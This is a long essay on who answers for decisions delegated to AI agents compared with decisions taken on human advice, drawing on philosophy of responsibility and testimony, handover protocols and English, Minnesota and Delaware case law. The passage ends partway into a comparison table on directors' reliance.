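# Responsibility for decisions delegated to AI systems, compared with decisions taken on human advice

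## What being responsible for a decision involves

Most important decisions rest partly on someone else's judgment. A manager can ask a colleague for his opinion, pay a professional for advice, or authorize a subordinate to decide for her. She can now also ask a chatbot, or let an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions through software tools as well as producing text) make the decision and carry it out. Each arrangement changes who does the work. People who argue about whether it also changes who must answer for the result often misunderstand each other, because "responsible" has several meanings in ordinary English.

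An example helps to distinguish the meanings of responsibility. A customer asks a wholesaler for 200,000 euros of trade credit, which would let it receive goods now and pay later. The wholesaler's credit manager has to decide whether to approve the request. She might mention the customer over lunch to a colleague, who thinks the firm is sound. She might commission a written opinion from an analyst. She might paste the customer's accounts into a chatbot and ask whether to approve. Or she might let an AI agent approve credit up to a limit, and the agent checks the file, grants the 200,000 euros and releases the order while she is busy with something else. In every version, the wholesaler ships the goods and the customer defaults.

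### The meanings of "responsible"

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a story about a sea captain, reprinted in Johnson's encyclopedia entry *Responsibility*, to show that the word "responsible" has several meanings. The captain was responsible for the safety of everyone aboard. He got drunk every night and was responsible for the loss of the ship, though he held the winter storms responsible. Doctors thought him sane, and so responsible for his actions, and the courts found him responsible for his negligence and for the deaths. Hart sorted these uses into four senses: the duties of a role, causing an outcome (the only sense that could apply to the storms), liability, and the mental capacity to understand and control one's conduct.

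Nobody doubts the credit manager's capacity, so a slightly different list is useful for her: having a task, causing the loss, owing reasons, deserving blame and being legally liable.

*Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) applies Hart's scheme to AI systems and splits the role sense into tasks, moral duties and legal duties. Deciding on credit is the manager's task, and she owes her employer reasonable care in doing it. An agent that approves orders also has a task, but on their account it has no duties, because it is neither a moral agent nor a legal person. They also warn against inferring from someone's role that they are to blame. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics states that responsibility for decisions based on an AI system should "always" be attributable to people and organisations according to their role in the system's life cycle. Porter and colleagues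 object that a system can behave unexpectedly and cause harm even though everyone did their job properly. Some roles are also unfair from the start because their duties are vague, conflicting or impossible to fulfil, as when a driver must safely take back control of an autonomous vehicle in under ten seconds.

The least demanding sense of responsibility is causing the outcome, which does not by itself imply blame. Porter and colleagues use a test from legal theory, under which something is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome, and the set would no longer suffice without it. The customer's insolvency, the approval and the shipment together suffice for the wholesaler's loss, but the other two would not suffice without the approval, so the approval is a cause. The colleague's remark or the chatbot's output is also a cause if it tipped the manager's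 decision, in the same way that a storm can be a cause.

Being responsible for a decision can also mean owing reasons for it. Gardner (2008), in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility*, argues that the most basic form of responsibility is the ability to explain what one did in terms of one's reasons. The credit manager can justify her decision by saying that approving was right, given the accounts and the payment record. Or she can excuse it by saying that approving was a mistake, but the customer had forged its accounts and she had good grounds to believe them. Even a poor explanation counts, as long as it gives her reasons and does not merely describe something that happened to her, like a gust of wind that blew her sideways. "The system approved it" describes how the credit came about, whereas "I relied on the system because its forecasts had held up for customers like this one" gives a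 reason that her finance director can assess.

Deserving blame takes more than having a duty to explain a decision. Johnson lists three conditions: the person could understand and control her behaviour, she did something she was not supposed to do (or failed to do something she should have done), and this caused harm. Johnson's example is a night guard at a bank who forgets to check a door and so lets a burglar in. Porter and colleagues add the condition that the person could reasonably have foreseen the consequences. A credit manager who read the accounts, followed company policy and was deceived by a skilful forgery must explain her decision but deserves little blame. A manager who never opened the file has the same duty to explain, but her explanation will show that she was at fault.

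Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, and a person can be liable without having done anything wrong. An employer may have to pay for an employee's wrong, and a manufacturer for a defect it took every precaution to prevent. Gardner mentions the insurer who must pay for storm damage, though nobody has done wrong. If the wholesaler had insured its customer credit, the insurer would pay the 200,000 euros, but the manager would still have to explain to her director why the customer got the credit.

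### Answering to someone

An explanation has to be given to someone. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, meaning the person or body that can call the actor to account. The actor owes the forum an explanation, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses "answerability" for the duty to give reasons, taken by itself.

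Bovens wrote about European public institutions, but his scheme fits a company well enough. After the default, the finance director asks the credit manager to account for the decision, questions her about its weaknesses and judges whether she acted well. If he decides she didn't, he might lower her approval limit or dismiss her. Bovens includes the possibility of consequences in the definition because without it the manager is only supplying information. The consequences need not be formal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot impose sanctions but are still very effective at getting people redress.

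In everyday use, "accountable" can also be praise for someone who behaves openly and fairly. Bovens, in *Two Concepts of Accountability*, distinguishes this sense, accountability as a virtue, from accountability as a mechanism through which a forum can hold someone to account. A conscientious credit manager whom nobody ever questions is accountable only in the first sense.

A company that installs an AI agent can easily mistake two things for accountability that the narrow definition excludes: a complete log of the agent's approvals and a cap on the credit it can grant. The log provides transparency, but nobody has accounted for the approvals unless someone has the job of reading the log and can question a person about it. The cap is a form of control. Bovens treats accountability as one form of control among several, and orders, incentives and limits can steer conduct in advance without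 obliging anyone to explain it afterwards.

### Advice and delegation

Advice is a judgment offered to someone who still makes the choice. Delegation gives another person or a system the authority to make the choice or carry it out. The two can be told apart by asking who judges whether the customer will pay, who decides to grant the credit, and who releases the goods. For comparison, suppose the manager could also authorise a deputy to approve orders of this size.

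| Arrangement | In the credit case | Who judges | Who chooses | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informal advice | Colleague over lunch | Colleague and manager | Manager | Manager |
| Commissioned advice | Analyst's written opinion | Analyst and manager | Manager | Manager |
| Delegation to a person | Deputy with an approval limit | Deputy | Deputy | Deputy |
| Delegation to a system | AI agent with an approval limit | Agent | Agent | Agent |

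The chatbot's answer counts as advice because the manager still makes the decision. It is less clear which kind of advice it is. She asked the chatbot as casually as she asked her colleague, but its answer may have been several pages long and looked like the analyst's report.

Each of these arrangements transfers some work, and delegation also transfers authority, but answerability does not automatically move with them. In a parliamentary democracy, as Bovens describes it, voters hand authority to representatives, who hand most of it to ministers, who hand much of it to civil servants. Accountability runs the opposite way, from civil servants to the minister, from the minister to parliament and, in some sense, from members of parliament to the voters at election time. A minister who delegates therefore gains someone who answers to her, but she still answers to parliament. Likewise, when the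 credit manager authorises a deputy, the deputy answers to her and she answers to the finance director.

Gardner's distinction helps to explain why. Nobody can pass on the ability to account for their own conduct, and no law can confer it on someone who lacks it. It also extends only to one's own actions. The deputy can give his reasons for approving the customer, but the reasons for giving him that limit are the manager's. People and laws can, however, reassign who bears the consequences of a wrong, which can include a duty to explain oneself to a particular person. The analyst might agree by contract to answer for errors in his report. An employer answers for certain wrongs of its employees simply because it is their employer. Such a change in who must answer for a claim, a task or a decision is a responsibility transfer. It requires a promise, a rule or a position that carries the duty,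 so getting someone else to do the work does not by itself transfer responsibility.

### What each version leaves open

The colleague's remark at lunch may have been a cause of the loss. Did he take on a duty to anyone by making it, and does it matter whether he knew that 200,000 euros depended on it?

The analyst knew, and he took a fee, but it is unclear whether he agreed to answer only for his reading of the accounts or for the recommendation as well. The manager needs to know how far she can defend herself by pointing to his opinion, and how much of it she should have checked.

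It is hard to say who the adviser is when the advice comes from the chatbot. Its output might match the analyst's report word for word, but it may be unclear whether the provider (the company that supplies the system) or anyone else has agreed to answer for it. If no one has, the manager may not be able to rely on the text as much as she could have relied on the analyst.

When the agent approves the order, no one at the wholesaler has considered this customer, so it is unclear who the decision owner is. The decision owner is the named person who must justify the decision and has the power to change or stop it. This might be the manager or, if someone else set the agent's limit, that person. The staff who configured the agent, the provider, and the wholesaler itself as deployer (the organisation that puts the system to use) also contribute to the decision.

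Bovens discusses an older form of this difficulty, the problem of many hands, in which so many people have shaped an outcome that outsiders cannot tell who contributed what. A forum can hold to account the organisation as a body, its head, any member it picks, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Bovens finds the last approach far more adequate morally. Officials at Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, had kept secret accounts, and it mattered whether someone had ordered them, condoned them or merely processed data. But this approach requires the forum to find out who did what, and holding the organisation to account is attractive because it avoids that inquiry. An AI agent adds the worry that every contributor may have had too little control or foresight to deserve blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

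### Responsibility redesign

Responsibility redesign means deciding, before an organisation puts an AI system to use, who answers for each part of a decision, and giving those people the means to do so. Organisations could mostly manage without it while AI systems only gave advice, because somebody had to read the output and choose. After a default, the finance director knew whom to ask. When an agent has authority to act, no person makes that choice in each case. The last human decisions behind a particular approval may be general ones made months earlier to buy the system, set its limit and leave it running. Unless the wholesaler has named someone to answer for those decisions, the director will find that several people each did a part but nobody decided on the customer.

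The same thing can happen without any formal grant of authority. LSI's *How AI adoption changes accountability across the organisation* (2025), an essay from a business school, describes recruiters who use a model to rank candidates for convenience, until the shortlists come to match the ranking and hiring managers stop challenging it. It also describes procurement staff who rarely grant exceptions to an automated risk score because the human route is slow. The essay reports no data on how common this drift is, so it shows only that it is plausible. That is reason enough to look at practice as well as job descriptions, since a credit manager who approves whatever the chatbot recommends still makes the choice on paper.

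Volume adds to the pressure. LSI points out that at a large enough scale, a 1 percent defect rate can mean hundreds of incidents a day. The essay favours named roles over committees and proposes a test: if an AI-enabled decision caused harm tomorrow, could the organisation explain within days what happened, who owned which part of the chain, what evidence people used and what will change before the system restarts? If the credit manager had only asked a colleague over lunch, she could answer most of that from memory. For the agent, she would need records and a list of names drawn up before the first order went through.

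## What asking a person for advice hands over, and what it does not

In the credit example, a colleague told the credit manager over lunch that the customer was sound, she approved the order, and the customer defaulted. When the finance director asks her why she expected the customer to pay, she can answer that her colleague told her it would. Most people would accept that as part of an answer, and the director might then ask the colleague how he knew. Philosophers who study testimony, meaning what we learn from other people's say-so, have a theory of why this is fair, called the assurance view. Angus Ross published a version of it in 1986, and Richard Moran and Edward Hinchman each developed it in papers published in 2005.

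### Taking someone's word

Defenders of the view start by distinguishing a person's word from ordinary evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of a fingerprint in an ice cream shop, which is evidence that someone was there whether or not he meant to leave it. An assurance, by contrast, supports a claim only because the speaker intends it to. So, on this view, a person who tells you something offers to answer for its truth, which gives you a different kind of reason to believe it.

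Hinchman (2005), in *Telling as Inviting to Trust*, describes telling someone something as inviting them to trust the speaker. For example, a woman sees that a man needs to know the time and tells him it is noon. If he carries on as though she had given him no reason to believe it, she can feel slighted. She would have no such complaint against a man who only overheard her telling someone else. She also couldn't complain if the man she told had seen her bang her watch against a lamp-post, because he would then be doubting the watch rather than her.

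On Hinchman's definition, a speaker tells a listener something when she asserts it, intending him to gain a reason to believe it by recognising that intention, and he does recognise it. He takes the reason by trusting her, and he is free to decline it. The reason is also provisional, since he may know something that outweighs it. By telling him, she accepts that if someone challenges the claim, he may require her to give a reason for it. If she can't, she has misled him. Hinchman traces the idea to J. L. Austin, who compared telling with promising and thought that a person who lightly says "I know" may be responsible for the trouble that follows.

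According to Schmitt's reconstruction of Moran's position in *The Assurance View of Testimony*, a speaker's assurance is enough to give the listener some reason to believe a claim, but whether that reason is good depends on background conditions, such as the speaker's sincerity and the care she took in forming the belief. The credit manager's colleague can therefore take responsibility for a claim he was not entitled to make. He would still have to explain why he made it, but his explanation would be poor.

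### Passing a challenge back

The main evidence for the assurance view is that people routinely answer challenges to what they were told by referring the challenger to the person who told them. In an example from Nickel's *Assurance views of testimony*, Frost tells a friend that Shakespeare's diaries are not in the library. When another friend, Macy, challenges the claim, the listener can reply that Frost told him so, without having to search the catalogue. Frost then has to justify the claim. If Frost heard it from someone else, Macy may have to pursue the question further back.

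The credit manager can do the same when the finance director asks how anyone could have thought the customer solvent. The colleague might answer that he had seen its latest accounts, or he might turn out to have been repeating what a salesman had told him. But she cannot leave the whole defence of even this one claim to him. Nickel points out that a guarantee does not help a listener if the speaker is lying, careless or incompetent, so the listener also needs grounds for trusting the speaker. He suggests that we might not expect young children to be able to state those grounds, but would expect it of adults in a professional environment. "He used to audit that company" gives the director something to assess, and is a much stronger answer than "He seemed sure". The manager has to supply this answer herself, because it concerns her reason for relying on him.

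A person who asks for advice cannot pass the decision back to the adviser. Harry Truman kept a sign on his desk reading "The buck stops here", and Nickel notes that Truman was referring to deciding, rather than justifying a claim. A president can ask anyone for information, but, as Truman said in his farewell address, "No one else can do the deciding for him."

The claim alone does not determine the decision, which also depends on how much the wholesaler could gain or lose. Suppose the goods cost the wholesaler 180,000 euros and it sells them for 200,000. It gains 20,000 euros if the customer pays and loses 180,000 if the customer pays nothing. If *p* is the probability that the customer pays, approving makes money on average only if 20,000 × *p* is greater than 180,000 × (1 − *p*), which means that *p* must exceed 0.9. If the goods had cost only 120,000 euros, the threshold would be 0.6.

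Suppose that by "sound" the colleague means the customer is about 80 percent likely to pay. That opinion supports approval for the cheaper goods and refusal for the more expensive ones, though it is equally honest and well founded in both cases. He can answer for the 80 percent, but not for the margin on the goods or how large a loss the wholesaler can absorb, because nobody asked him about them and he may not know them. The manager had to combine those with his opinion, and the finance director will want to hear how she did it.

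### What the colleague may have said

So far the colleague has said outright that the customer is sound. Advice given over lunch is seldom that definite, and small changes in wording change what responsibility the colleague takes on.

A person who advises a manager over lunch might be guessing. Goldberg (2010), in *Assertion, Testimony and the Epistemic Significance of Speech*, argues that people can learn even from a speculation. His example is a speaker with such exacting standards that her guesses are more reliable than most people's assertions. A listener who knows her record can reasonably believe what she guesses, but he is relying on his own knowledge of that record, since someone who speculates does not claim to have good grounds. More generally, Goldberg argues that the further a remark falls short of assertion, the more work the hearer must do before she can know something on the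 strength of it. The same holds when she can't tell whether the speaker was asserting or guessing. A manager with that doubt can ask the adviser.

He might also have said that the customer was sound but that she shouldn't take his word for it. Hinchman gives the example of a speaker who corrects someone about the age of the Liar Paradox (the puzzle of a sentence that declares itself false) and then refers him to an ancient book. On Hinchman's analysis, the speaker still asserts the point but has withdrawn the telling, so he no longer asks for trust. People can achieve the same effect by speaking indirectly. In another of Hinchman's examples, Stephen wants Anna to realise that she was cruel to her mother, but he knows that saying so will start a row, so he muses aloud that some of the remarks seemed a bit cruel. Anna learns what he thinks, but he has given her no special right to demand that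 he justify it. A colleague who murmurs that "they always seem to pay" may be doing something similar, whether or not he intends to.

The colleague might instead have recommended approval. Hinchman's companion paper, *Advising as Inviting to Trust* (2005), distinguishes advice from testimony. An adviser tries to give the other person a reason to act and speaks out of concern for that person's interests, which requires more knowledge than stating a fact. If someone who hardly knows you gives advice that presumes close familiarity with your daily life, the advice itself is a sign that you shouldn't trust him. Someone who only relays a third person's view of what is good for you isn't advising you in this sense, because he asks you to believe only that the other person said it. So if the colleague told the manager to approve the credit without knowing her margin or the size of the order, his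 advice itself gave her a reason to doubt it.

| What the colleague says | What the manager can refer back to him | What she must still explain |
|---|---|---|
| "They're sound." | How he knew | Why she trusted him, and why "sound" was good enough for this order |
| "I'd guess they're sound." | Whether that was honestly his guess | Why she acted on a guess |
| "They're sound, but look at the accounts." | Whether he really believed it | What she found in the accounts, or why she didn't look |
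| "I'd give them the credit." | His reasons for recommending it | Why she followed the recommendation |

In all four rows, the colleague has helped her without agreeing to make the decision or to answer for it.

### A rule for speakers, or a commitment to a listener

Philosophers disagree about where the speaker's burden comes from, and Nickel sorts their answers into two groups. On norm-of-assertion views, it comes from a general rule of conversation that people should assert only what they know or have sufficient reason to believe. The rule applies to anyone who asserts something, and hearers may rely on speakers to follow it. On real-commitment views, an assurance is a special kind of assertion, closer to a promise, in which the speaker binds herself, in most versions to particular people.

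A student may write in an exam, with complete confidence, that a treaty dates from 1648, but she does not suppose that anyone will use her answer to settle the question. Real-commitment theorists can say that she has asserted the date without assuring anyone of it. Krista Lawlor, whose 2013 book Nickel draws on, makes the same point about a committee chair who states that a stimulus package will reduce unemployment and expects colleagues to disagree. For Lawlor, giving an assurance means claiming to know something and undertaking to defend the claim against any reasonable alternative, so that the listener can stop inquiring, at least for now.

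What the colleague owed depends on which family of views is right. Under a norm of assertion, he owed adequate grounds as soon as he said flatly that the customer was sound, even if he thought they were just chatting. On a real-commitment view, what he owed depends on whether he was inviting her to rely on him, and for what purpose.

What the colleague has to answer for depends partly on whether he knew that 200,000 euros rested on his remark. Nickel adapts an example of Lawlor's in which Serena assures Henrik that some leftovers are still edible. In Nickel's version, Henrik has a device that reads Serena's beliefs and accurately reports that she thinks the food is fine. That may not be enough for Henrik, who recently had food poisoning and wants stronger evidence than she would. When Serena assures him herself, she can adjust what she says to his standards, and Nickel, following Hinchman's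 later work, takes this adjustment to be part of what she commits herself to. A colleague who doesn't know that a large order is at stake can't make that adjustment, so he answers for his remark by the standards of the conversation he thought he was having. If the manager had told him the amount and he had repeated that the customer was sound, he would have had a good deal more to defend.

The comparison with promising is loose, however. Schmitt observes that a promise takes effect only if the other person accepts it. If he promises Elmer and Alma that he will weed the garden and Alma just shrugs, she cannot later complain about the weeds. An assurance takes effect without being accepted, because the speaker has already vouched for the claim. An irresponsible promise also binds as firmly as a careful one, whereas a careless assurance gives the listener no good reason to believe the claim.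 Emphasis adds nothing to the force of a promise, but a more emphatic assurance gives a better reason for belief, other things being equal. So the colleague cannot defend himself by pointing out that the manager only nodded, and he has more to answer for if he said "absolutely sound" than if he said "sound, I think".

### The eavesdropper

Jennifer Lackey devised the best-known objection to the assurance view. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, your friend tells you that the ice cream shop is open, and Evelyn overhears without either of you knowing. Evelyn is as good a judge of testimony as you are, has the same background information about your friend, and has no more reason than you to doubt what he says. Your friend assured only you, yet it is hard to see how your belief could be better supported than hers. If it isn't, the assurance contributed nothing to your knowledge.

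Benjamin McMyler replies that you have a right to pass a challenge back to your friend, but Evelyn does not, because he never undertook to answer to her. She can still treat his words as evidence, as she might treat a queue outside the shop. Lawlor disagrees and gives bystanders the same right of challenge as the intended audience. Nickel cites some experimental evidence, from a 2015 paper by John Turri, that people do not ordinarily give eavesdroppers this right. He adds that good manners could explain the result, since it intrudes on a stranger's privacy to demand that he justify a remark he made to someone else.

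McMyler's reply does not refute Lackey's point about knowledge. A warehouse supervisor who overhears the colleague has as much reason as the manager to believe that the customer is sound. But the reply is enough for the question of responsibility. If the supervisor then lends the customer his own savings, most people would think he has less cause than the manager to reproach the colleague. The assurance view looks much stronger as an account of who may demand a defence of a claim than as an account of who has good reason to believe it.

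Other objections support the same conclusion. Hinchman's definition requires a listener to recognise what the speaker intends him to recognise about her intentions. According to research cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most children can't do this until they are five or six, though they learn a lot from their parents before then. Schmitt accepts that an assurance can give someone a practical reason to trust the speaker, but denies that this gives them a reason to think the claim is true.

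Nickel ends with the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch social psychologist and dean whose fraud came to light in 2011. Colleagues and doctoral students who had no part in the fraud believed what he told them about his data without checking enough to expose it. He had the training, the publications and a reputation to protect, so his assurances looked highly reliable. Nickel concludes that where standards are high, as in science, relying on other people is reasonable only with substantial independent checks. A credit decision worth 200,000 euros arguably calls for high standards too. The manager may be entitled to complain to her colleague and still be at fault for never opening the accounts.

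### Why people ask anyway

People often ask for advice to share the burden of a decision, which may seem odd if the decision stays with the person who asks. Harvey and Fischer (1997), in *Taking advice*, tested why people take advice. They gave participants a low, medium or high level of training on a task in which some judgments mattered more than others. In the test session that followed, participants could take advice but got no more feedback on their performance.

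In *Taking advice*, Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced participants took some advice from novices, and attributed this to a reluctance to reject help outright. All participants took more advice from people with more experience than themselves, and the amount rose with the difference in experience, which is consistent with wanting better judgments. Neither motive easily explains why experienced participants took about twice as much advice on the most important judgments. Harvey and Fischer suggested that these participants were sharing responsibility where the risk of error was high.

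The researchers inferred that from how much advice people took, and other explanations fit. Someone who wants to be accurate also has more reason to consult others when a mistake would have serious consequences. Some evidence from outside the laboratory task supports the researchers' reading. Kennedy, Kleinmuntz and Peecher reported in 1997 that accountants doing complex audits tend to seek advice partly for the sake of appearances and to strengthen the justification for their decisions. Neither finding shows that advisers end up sharing the responsibility. After lunch with a colleague, a credit manager may feel less alone with a decision and be better able to defend it, while the colleague has no idea that he has shared in anything. How observers distribute blame after a bad outcome is a separate question, which researchers have also tested with machines as advisers.

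### Handing over on purpose

People who need to transfer responsibility do so explicitly. Flight instructors in the United States teach a short spoken routine for exchanging the controls of an aircraft, which the Federal Aviation Administration recommends. The instructor says, "You have the flight controls." The student replies, "I have the flight controls," and the instructor repeats the first phrase and looks to check. The instructor keeps flying until the student replies. The routine guards against each pilot thinking the other is flying, or both trying to fly at once.

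The words give the student only the task of flying. Federal regulations make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and give that pilot the final authority over it, and handing over the controls does not change who the pilot in command is. An instructor in command who watches a student fly towards a hillside cannot excuse herself by saying that he had the controls.

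Hospitals face a similar problem at every change of shift, when one doctor goes home and another takes over patients he may never have met. The I-PASS handover method gives their conversation a fixed order. The outgoing doctor states how ill the patient is, summarises the case, lists what needs doing and by whom, and explains what might go wrong and what to do about it. The incoming doctor then restates the main points in his own words and asks questions. The name stands for illness severity, patient summary, action list, situation awareness and synthesis by the receiver.

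Starmer and colleagues (2014), in *Changes in Medical Errors after Implementation of a Handoff Program*, tested the method with trainee doctors on the children's wards of nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors for six months before the programme and six months after it, across 10,740 admissions. Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23 percent. Preventable adverse events, which are injuries caused by errors, fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100, a drop of 30 percent. Injuries that nobody could have prevented hardly changed, which makes it less likely that the hospitals had begun to admit healthier patients. Handovers averaged about two and a half minutes per patient in both periods.

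The study had no comparison group of hospitals working without the programme over the same months, so some of the improvement might have come from other changes. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals. The hospitals also introduced I-PASS together with training, observation by senior doctors and a campaign to keep staff using it, so the results don't show how much the incoming doctor's restatement contributed. Starmer and colleagues measured harm to patients rather than whether doctors agreed about who was responsible for what. Still, a doctor who has just repeated that he will check a blood result at midnight would find it hard to claim later that the task was not his.

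At lunch, the manager did not ask her colleague to take anything on, he did not agree to, and neither of them mentioned the amount. If she wanted someone else to decide, say because she was going on leave, she would need the authority to hand the decision over and a person willing to take it. She might tell her deputy to decide all credit requests up to 250,000 euros until the 14th, and to ring the finance director about anything larger. The deputy would repeat the limit and the date and accept, and she would copy the director in so that the director knows whom to question. The deputy would then be the decision owner for the customer's 200,000 euros, though the manager would still answer for the limit she gave him.

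## When the law lets someone rely on a human adviser

The credit manager can ask her colleague to defend the advice he gave her at lunch, but the law determines whether he has to pay for the loss. People who act on bad advice may want to recover their losses from the adviser, and they may also have to defend their own decision to rely on the advice. Courts decide these questions separately, so a company director can be blameless for trusting an adviser even if the company can recover nothing from that adviser.

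### A bank reference given "without responsibility"

The leading English case on careless advice, *Hedley Byrne & Co Ltd v Heller & Partners Ltd*, began with a question much like the credit manager's. Hedley Byrne, a firm of advertising agents, had a large order from a customer called Easipower and stood to lose money if Easipower could not pay. It had its bank ask Easipower's bank, Heller & Partners, whether Easipower was creditworthy. Heller replied, in a letter marked "without responsibility", that Easipower was good for its ordinary business engagements. Easipower failed, and Hedley Byrne lost £17,000 and sued Heller for answering carelessly.

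The agents had no contract with Heller, so their claim would normally have failed. Skrine's *Mind Your Words* recounts that in 1951 the Court of Appeal had refused to allow claims for purely financial loss caused by a careless statement unless the parties had a contract or a fiduciary relationship (one in which someone must put another's interests first). The House of Lords changed the rule in 1963, holding that an adviser can owe a duty of care without a contract if he has assumed responsibility for the advice. Lord Devlin described this responsibility as "voluntarily accepted or undertaken", in a passage reproduced in *Banker's Liability for Negligent Reference*. A solicitor accepts it towards a client generally, whereas someone who answers a single inquiry may accept it for one transaction only.

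Few advisers say that they accept responsibility, so courts infer it from the circumstances. The law reporter's summary of the case, quoted by the legal research service Alexi, lists three conditions. Someone must have asked for information or advice in the ordinary course of business or professional affairs. A reasonable person in the adviser's position would have known that the inquirer was trusting him or relying on his skill. The adviser must also have chosen to answer without making it clear that he did not accept responsibility. Lord Reid pointed out that a person in this position has three options, which Skrine also discusses. He can decline to answer, answer with a warning that he accepts no responsibility or has not looked into the matter properly, or simply answer. If he simply answers, he owes the inquirer reasonable care.

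Heller had given its free opinion with a warning, so the agents lost, and the House of Lords did not need to decide whether the bank had been careless. *Absence of Negligence in Hedley Byrne v Heller* adds that the request for the reference was made on the basis that Heller would answer without responsibility. A disclaimer does not always protect an adviser in Britain today, because the Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 requires a business that disclaims liability for negligence to show that the disclaimer is reasonable. In 1989 the House of Lords refused to let a surveyor rely on one against the buyer of a modest house.

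The requirement of a business or professional setting excludes most conversation. Lord Reid observed that even careful people give definite opinions on social occasions without the thought they would give to a professional inquiry. Judges have disagreed about people who answer a serious question outside their line of work. In *Mutual Life and Citizens' Assurance Company Ltd v Evatt*, the Privy Council, which then heard appeals from Australia, considered an insurer that did not give investment advice as part of its business and claimed no skill in it. The majority held that the insurer owed an inquirer only an honest answer. Lord Reid and Lord Morris, who had sat in *Hedley Byrne*, dissented.

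The credit manager's colleague therefore has a good defence. He was chatting over lunch, and if assessing customers is not his job, the majority in *Evatt* would have required him only to be honest. The analyst does not have this defence, because he was paid for a considered opinion.

### What the adviser thought the advice was for

An adviser who accepts responsibility does so for a particular purpose. In *Caparo Industries Plc v Dickman* (1990), Caparo had begun buying shares in another company, Fidelity, a few days before Fidelity published its accounts to shareholders. Caparo said it relied on those accounts when it bought more shares and took Fidelity over, and it sued the auditors, Touche Ross, for auditing the accounts negligently. The House of Lords held that the auditors owed Caparo no duty even if the allegations were true. An adviser was liable for this kind of loss only if he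 gave the advice to a known recipient, for a specific purpose that he knew about, and the recipient relied on it. Parliament required audits so that shareholders could exercise their rights together at general meetings. Caparo was a shareholder when it read the accounts, but it had used them to decide what to buy.

The UK Supreme Court took an equally strict view of a bank reference in 2018. The Playboy Club, a casino, had obtained the reference through an associated company, Burlington. The bank had addressed it to Burlington, and the court held that the bank owed a duty only to that company. The law firm Bird & Bird's *Bank references* explains that an adviser must assume responsibility to an identifiable person or group, rather than to the world at large. So if the analyst writes his opinion for the wholesaler's 200,000-euro order, the customer's landlord cannot sue him over it. The wholesaler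 may also have trouble suing him if it uses the same report a year later to support an order for two million.

The person relying on advice must also behave reasonably. In *Steel and another v NRAM Ltd (formerly NRAM Plc)* (2018), the solicitor Jane Steel acted for a borrower selling one of three mortgaged business units. The lender had agreed to release that unit in return for repayment of £495,000 of a loan of about £1.2 million. The evening before the sale, Steel emailed the lender, wrongly stating that the borrower was paying off the whole loan and asking it to release its security over all three units. The manager with authority to approve this forwarded her email to his administration team a minute after receiving it, without checking the lender's own file. The borrower later went into liquidation.

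The UK Supreme Court called Steel's email grossly careless but held that she owed the lender nothing, reversing an award of almost £370,000. In *Supreme Court decision in Steel and another (Appellants) v. NRAM Ltd (Respondent)*, the barrister Rushton (2018) summarises the court's reason as being that it was neither reasonable nor foreseeable for the lender to rely on the other side's solicitor without checking its own records. Steel was acting for the borrower, so the lender had more reason to check than a client would have. Still, if the wholesaler's own ledger shows a customer paying three months late, its credit manager will struggle to argue that she reasonably relied on someone who told her the customer paid on time.

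### Doctors who ask a colleague

Doctors often stop a colleague in a corridor, describe a patient and ask for an opinion. American doctors call this a curbside consultation. In most US jurisdictions, according to *Curbside Consults in Clinical Medicine* (2022), the doctor who gives an informal opinion is protected from malpractice claims because he has no doctor-patient relationship with the patient. The treating doctor remains responsible. She has examined the patient, can read the records and is free to ignore her colleague's opinion.

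The Minnesota Supreme Court found a duty without such a relationship in *Warren v. Dinter* (2019). Susan Warren went to a clinic with abdominal pain, fever and chills. Tests showed a very high white blood cell count, and the nurse practitioner, Sherry Simon, believed that Warren had an infection and should be in hospital. Simon could not admit patients to the local hospital, which belonged to a different organisation. She rang the hospital, which assigned her call at random to Richard Dinter, one of the doctors on duty to decide on admissions.

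They spoke for about ten minutes. Simon said Dinter told her that diabetes had probably caused the results and that Warren did not need to be admitted. Dinter disputed her account of what each of them had said. Simon then consulted a doctor at her own clinic, who agreed that diabetes could explain the white cell count, and she sent Warren home. Three days later Warren's son found her dead. She had died of sepsis from an untreated staph infection.

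The lower courts dismissed the son's claim because Dinter had never been Warren's doctor. The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed. It held that a doctor acting in a professional capacity owes a duty to someone who is not a patient if the doctor can reasonably foresee that the person will rely on what the doctor does and be harmed if the doctor is careless. The court acknowledged that most states have a different rule, but it traced Minnesota's to a 1919 case in which a doctor wrongly told parents that their daughter's scarlet fever was no longer contagious. In 1980 the same court had reasoned similarly about a lawyer who told a woman at their only meeting that he did not think she had a case. By the time she looked into it again, the deadline for suing had passed.

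The case had not yet gone to trial, so the judges had to assume that Simon's account was true, and they did not decide whether Dinter had been negligent. They also said their ruling was not about informal advice. Simon was following the hospital's admissions procedure when she rang, and Dinter had the power to keep her patient out of the only hospital in the area. If her account was right, he made a decision about Warren rather than just offering an opinion.

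Justice Anderson, dissenting, thought that Dinter could not have foreseen that Simon would treat one phone call as final. Simon could have sent Warren to the emergency department, as the doctor at her clinic had once done when a hospital doctor refused to admit a patient. She had also testified that Dinter was only one of two physicians who changed her mind. The majority replied that one professional's carelessness does not excuse another's. On that view, both can be liable. The son had already sued the clinic's owner over Simon's conduct and settled, so asking Dinter had not protected the clinic from a claim.

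Miller (2020), in *Torts*, warns that the court's test could end curbside consultations. The judges tried to prevent this by declining to rule on informal advice, but her concern is reasonable. A specialist who answers a colleague's question in a corridor can usually foresee that the colleague will follow the advice, so if foreseeable reliance were enough, he would owe the patient a duty too. The better reason for treating Dinter differently is that he controlled whether Warren got a hospital bed.

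### What directors can rely on, and what they have to do themselves

The directors of a large company cannot check everything they are told, and legislatures let them rely on others under certain conditions. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, directors who meet the conditions in section 141(e) of the General Corporation Law are "fully protected", as quoted in The D&O Diary, a blog on directors' liability. Australia's Corporations Act covers advice in section 189 and delegated powers in section 190.

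| | Delaware, section 141(e) | Australia, section 189 | Australia, section 190 |
|---|---|---|---|
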